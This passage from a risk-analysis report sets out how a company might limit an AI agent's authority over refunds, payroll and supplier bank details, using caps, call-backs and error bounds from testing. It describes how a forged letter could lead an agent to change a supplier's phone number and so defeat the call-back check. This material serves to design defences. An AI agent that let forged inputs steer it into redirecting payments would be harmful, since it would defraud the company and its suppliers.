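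The guarantee depends on how accurate the reserves are, and Chen leaves a full empirical check of them to later work. Nobody can set a reserve for an action whose harm they can't estimate. Chen partly recognises this, writing that reversing an obligation to a third party "cannot be priced at any budget". Yet the system still gives such obligations a reserve, and in the refund simulation it released them once the budget was large enough. Chen's classification would probably treat a change to a supplier's bank details as an ordinary edit rather than an obligation of this kind, because the company can restore the overwritten value.

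The reserve is easy to set when an action has a natural maximum loss, as a refund does but a change of bank details does not. A mistaken £80 refund costs at most £80, so an £80 reserve always covers it. A monthly ceiling on refunds is therefore the simplest version of Chen's budget, and it requires no probability estimate.

### Refunds and bank details

Suppose the accounts department from the start of this report wants its agent to refund customers and change suppliers' bank details. All the figures here are invented. The finance director will accept refund losses of up to £60,000 a month. She will also accept failures with no maximum loss, but only one every five years on average, or 0.2 a year. She sets both limits before anyone tests the agent.

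The company's payment provider blocks further refunds once they reach £50,000 in a month. Even if every refund were wrong, the company could lose only £50,000 that month. This is less than £60,000, so refunds pass step 3 whatever the agent's error rate. The company would still want to measure the error rate, because an agent that wastes £50,000 a month is not worth having.

The cap has to cover every way the agent can give money back. If the agent can also issue store credit, the provider's cap on refunds does not limit the total. Someone must also check the refunds each month, since three months of unnoticed errors could cost £150,000. If a fraudster uses up the monthly cap by the fifth, honest customers have to wait or ask an employee.

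Changes to bank details have no cap, so the company moves to step 4. It gives the agent 600 varied requests, including forgeries, and the agent makes no wrong change. By the rule of three, the upper limit on its failure rate is 3/600, or 0.5%. Suppliers request 2,000 changes a year, so the company could expect as many as

2,000 × 0.005 = 10 wrong changes a year

This is 50 times what the finance director will accept. The company therefore adds a call-back, in which an employee phones the supplier on the number already on file before the change takes effect. In a separate test, employees catch all 300 wrong changes that the company has planted, which puts the upper limit on the miss rate at 3/300, or 1%. If the call-back is no more likely to miss the agent's errors than the planted ones, the limit falls to

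10 × 0.01 = 0.1 wrong changes a year

The agent now passes. But if one forgery can defeat both the agent and the call-back, the call-back may add no protection, leaving the limit at 10. For example, a fraudster might first send a letter that "updates" the supplier's phone number, so that an employee who later calls the number on file reaches the fraudster.

Combining the limits also reduces the company's confidence in the result. Each limit has 95% confidence, so each test has at most a 5% chance of producing a limit that is too low. In the worst case the two errors never occur together, so the chance of at least one is 10% and the joint confidence is 90%. To restore 95%, the company could calculate each limit at 97.5% confidence, which replaces 3/*n* with about 3.7/*n*. The combined limit would rise from 0.1 to about 0.15 wrong changes a year, still below 0.2.

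Whether the two controls fail independently matters far more than this adjustment. A rate of 0.2 in 2,000 is one in 10,000, and demonstrating it by testing the agent and the call-back together would take 30,000 trials without a failure. The company ran 900 trials in all and is relying on the assumption of independence in place of the other 29,100, so it needs a good reason to believe that assumption.

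One such reason would be that the phone numbers come from a separate source and a letter alone is not enough to change them. The company might record the numbers when it signs a contract and require a visit or a video call to change them. If it cannot secure the numbers, step 5 applies, and the agent may draft a change but its account has no permission to enter one.

The company could reconsider the decision once it has secured the phone numbers. Alternatively, it could cap total payments to all recently changed accounts until the suppliers confirm that the money arrived. The cap would return the decision to step 3, although honest suppliers who had just changed banks might have to wait for large payments.

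### Terminal 3's payroll ceiling

Terminal 3's payroll agent is the closest real counterpart to the capped refunds. The human-resources director caps each monthly run, and secure hardware enforces the cap. The credential the director issues also specifies which employees' records the agent may use, the rates for compulsory contributions, and limits on expense claims. It covers one payroll cycle, so the agent's permission lapses unless the director issues a new credential.

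A payroll ceiling can still allow a large loss because it doesn't control who gets paid. Suppose monthly base salaries total £1 million and the director adds a 5% margin, making the ceiling £1.05 million. The company could overpay by at most £50,000, but the agent could send the full £1.05 million to the wrong people without exceeding the ceiling. A company that could not survive losing a month's payroll would fail step 3 if it relied on the ceiling alone.

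Terminal 3 adds a second limit. According to IMDA, the secure hardware withholds salary figures and bank details from the agent, which receives only reference codes for employees. If this works as Terminal 3 describes, a hijacked agent has no obvious way to send the payroll to an outsider's account, and wrong payments would go to employees, from whom the company could try to recover them. The design therefore caps payments and excludes the agent from bank details, as the invented company does if it cannot defend its call-back. Terminal 3 does not explain how an employee's bank details get changed, and a fraudster would probably target that process next.

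### Permitted steps that combine into an excluded effect

An agent can sometimes produce a forbidden effect through steps that are each allowed. If the company bars its agent from changing bank details but lets it update phone numbers, a forged letter can lead the agent to enter the fraudster's number. A clerk then calls that number to verify a change of bank details, the fraudster confirms it, and the clerk enters the new account. The company's money goes to the fraudster even though the agent and the clerk both followed the rules.

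Armesto and Kolb recognise this problem and require not only that each step be permitted, but also that the whole sequence meet requirements such as the separation of duties. Hsu and colleagues note that the steps can also be split among several agents, with one retrieving data, another preparing a transaction and a third submitting it. Reviewing each agent's permissions separately would miss what the agents can do together.

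The best reply is to apply step 1 to the whole process. Changing a phone number can defeat the call-back, so it belongs in the same class as changing bank details and needs the same restriction. Caps should likewise apply to the account the money leaves, so that three agents that can issue refunds share one £50,000 ceiling instead of having one each.

Software can also check sequences of actions as they unfold. Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, another preprint, describe a system that judges an agent's whole path of actions. When one agent delegates to another, the second gets no more authority than the first had, and any requirement for human approval carries over. In their own evaluation, the system intervened in 94.8% of policy violations, and agents completed 86.9% of their tasks. The system would be useful as an extra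 layer, but it did not intervene in about one violation in 20, which is too many for an action whose harm has no limit.

This reply is incomplete because nobody can list every harmful combination in advance. A company can start with the excluded effect and work backwards, asking what an attacker would need to change to cause it. That should reveal the phone number, but it may miss a route that depends on a system the company has forgotten.

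### Where excluded work goes

Excluding the agent does not abolish the work. If a clerk who gets one change in 200 wrong takes over all 2,000 changes, the company should expect

2,000 ÷ 200 = 10 wrong changes a year

This equals the upper limit for the agent alone, and the agent's true rate may be much lower. The rule could therefore exclude an agent that is safer than the person who replaces it. None of the organisations in the table has published error rates for people doing the work it withheld from agents, so the cases do not show how often this happens.

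The company can find out by testing the clerk on the same 600 requests as the agent. If the clerk does worse, that is a reason to improve the process for both, starting with the call-back. It is not by itself a reason to let the agent make the changes, because the two can fail in different ways. A forgery that fools the agent may fool it every time, while a clerk may become suspicious after the second letter in the same style. If the clerk's errors are just as repeatable, the company should let whichever makes fewer mistakes do the work.

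Employees may also respond to an exclusion by using an unapproved AI tool. A clerk with 40 changes to enter by Friday might give a personal AI assistant the suppliers' letters and a login to the accounts system. That assistant would have full permission to edit bank details, with no cap, log or call-back designed for it. Taneja and Weber similarly argue that people end up switching off approval gates that interrupt them at every consequential action. They assume this rather than measure it, but the popularity of automatic approval among Claude Code's users gives it some support.

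A company can reduce the temptation to use unapproved tools by withholding only the harmful step from the approved agent. If that agent can still read the letter, find the supplier's record and draft the change, the clerk has less to gain from another tool. The company should also enforce the limit in the accounts system, where it applies to every user. For example, the system could hold each change until a second employee confirms the call-back from a separate account. A personal AI assistant using the clerk's login could then propose a change but not complete it.

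Clerks will still have to do some of the work. If entering a change and making the call takes a clerk ten minutes, 2,000 changes a year take about 333 hours. The company should record that figure beside the exclusion, because it helps in deciding how much to spend on better evidence. Spending £5,000 on securing phone numbers and testing the call-back would be sensible if it freed half of those hours, but spending £100,000 would not.

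### Exclusions that outlast their reasons

A manager has little reason to lift an exclusion, even after the software has improved or the original danger has gone, because nobody gets blamed for an accident it prevented and few people notice the work it slows down. An exclusion can also be lifted too early, when a product team wants a new feature and no one has written down what evidence the feature would need.

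An exclusion should expire for the same reason a risk acceptance should. In Hsu and colleagues' two worked examples, a claim that an agent is reliable lasts for one month or until something material changes, whichever comes first. A company could review exclusions less often, perhaps every six months, because an outdated exclusion usually wastes time rather than money. If the review finds no new evidence, the exclusion should continue, but a named person should have to renew it and state the reason.

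The failure rate an operator can tolerate should determine how much evidence is needed to lift the restriction. Taneja and Weber criticise the common practice of letting an agent act alone after ten problem-free approvals. As with the ten blood-thinner renewals in the Utah example, ten clean results cannot rule out a failure rate of about one in four. Taneja and Weber calculate that this practice requires only between a third and a fifteenth of the evidence needed under an operator's own stated policy. Their system calculates the required number from the failure rate the operator says it can tolerate. For the bank details, that number is 30,000 joint trials, or far fewer if the company can defend its claim that the call-back is independent.

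Few companies will run 30,000 trials, so a trigger based on testing alone could make the exclusion permanent in practice. The company should also list changes that would make the old reasoning obsolete, such as a bank service that confirms who owns an account before money moves. Where the exclusion comes from a law, as with dismissals in California, the record should name the law as the trigger instead of a number of clean trials, so that someone reviews the exclusion when the law changes.
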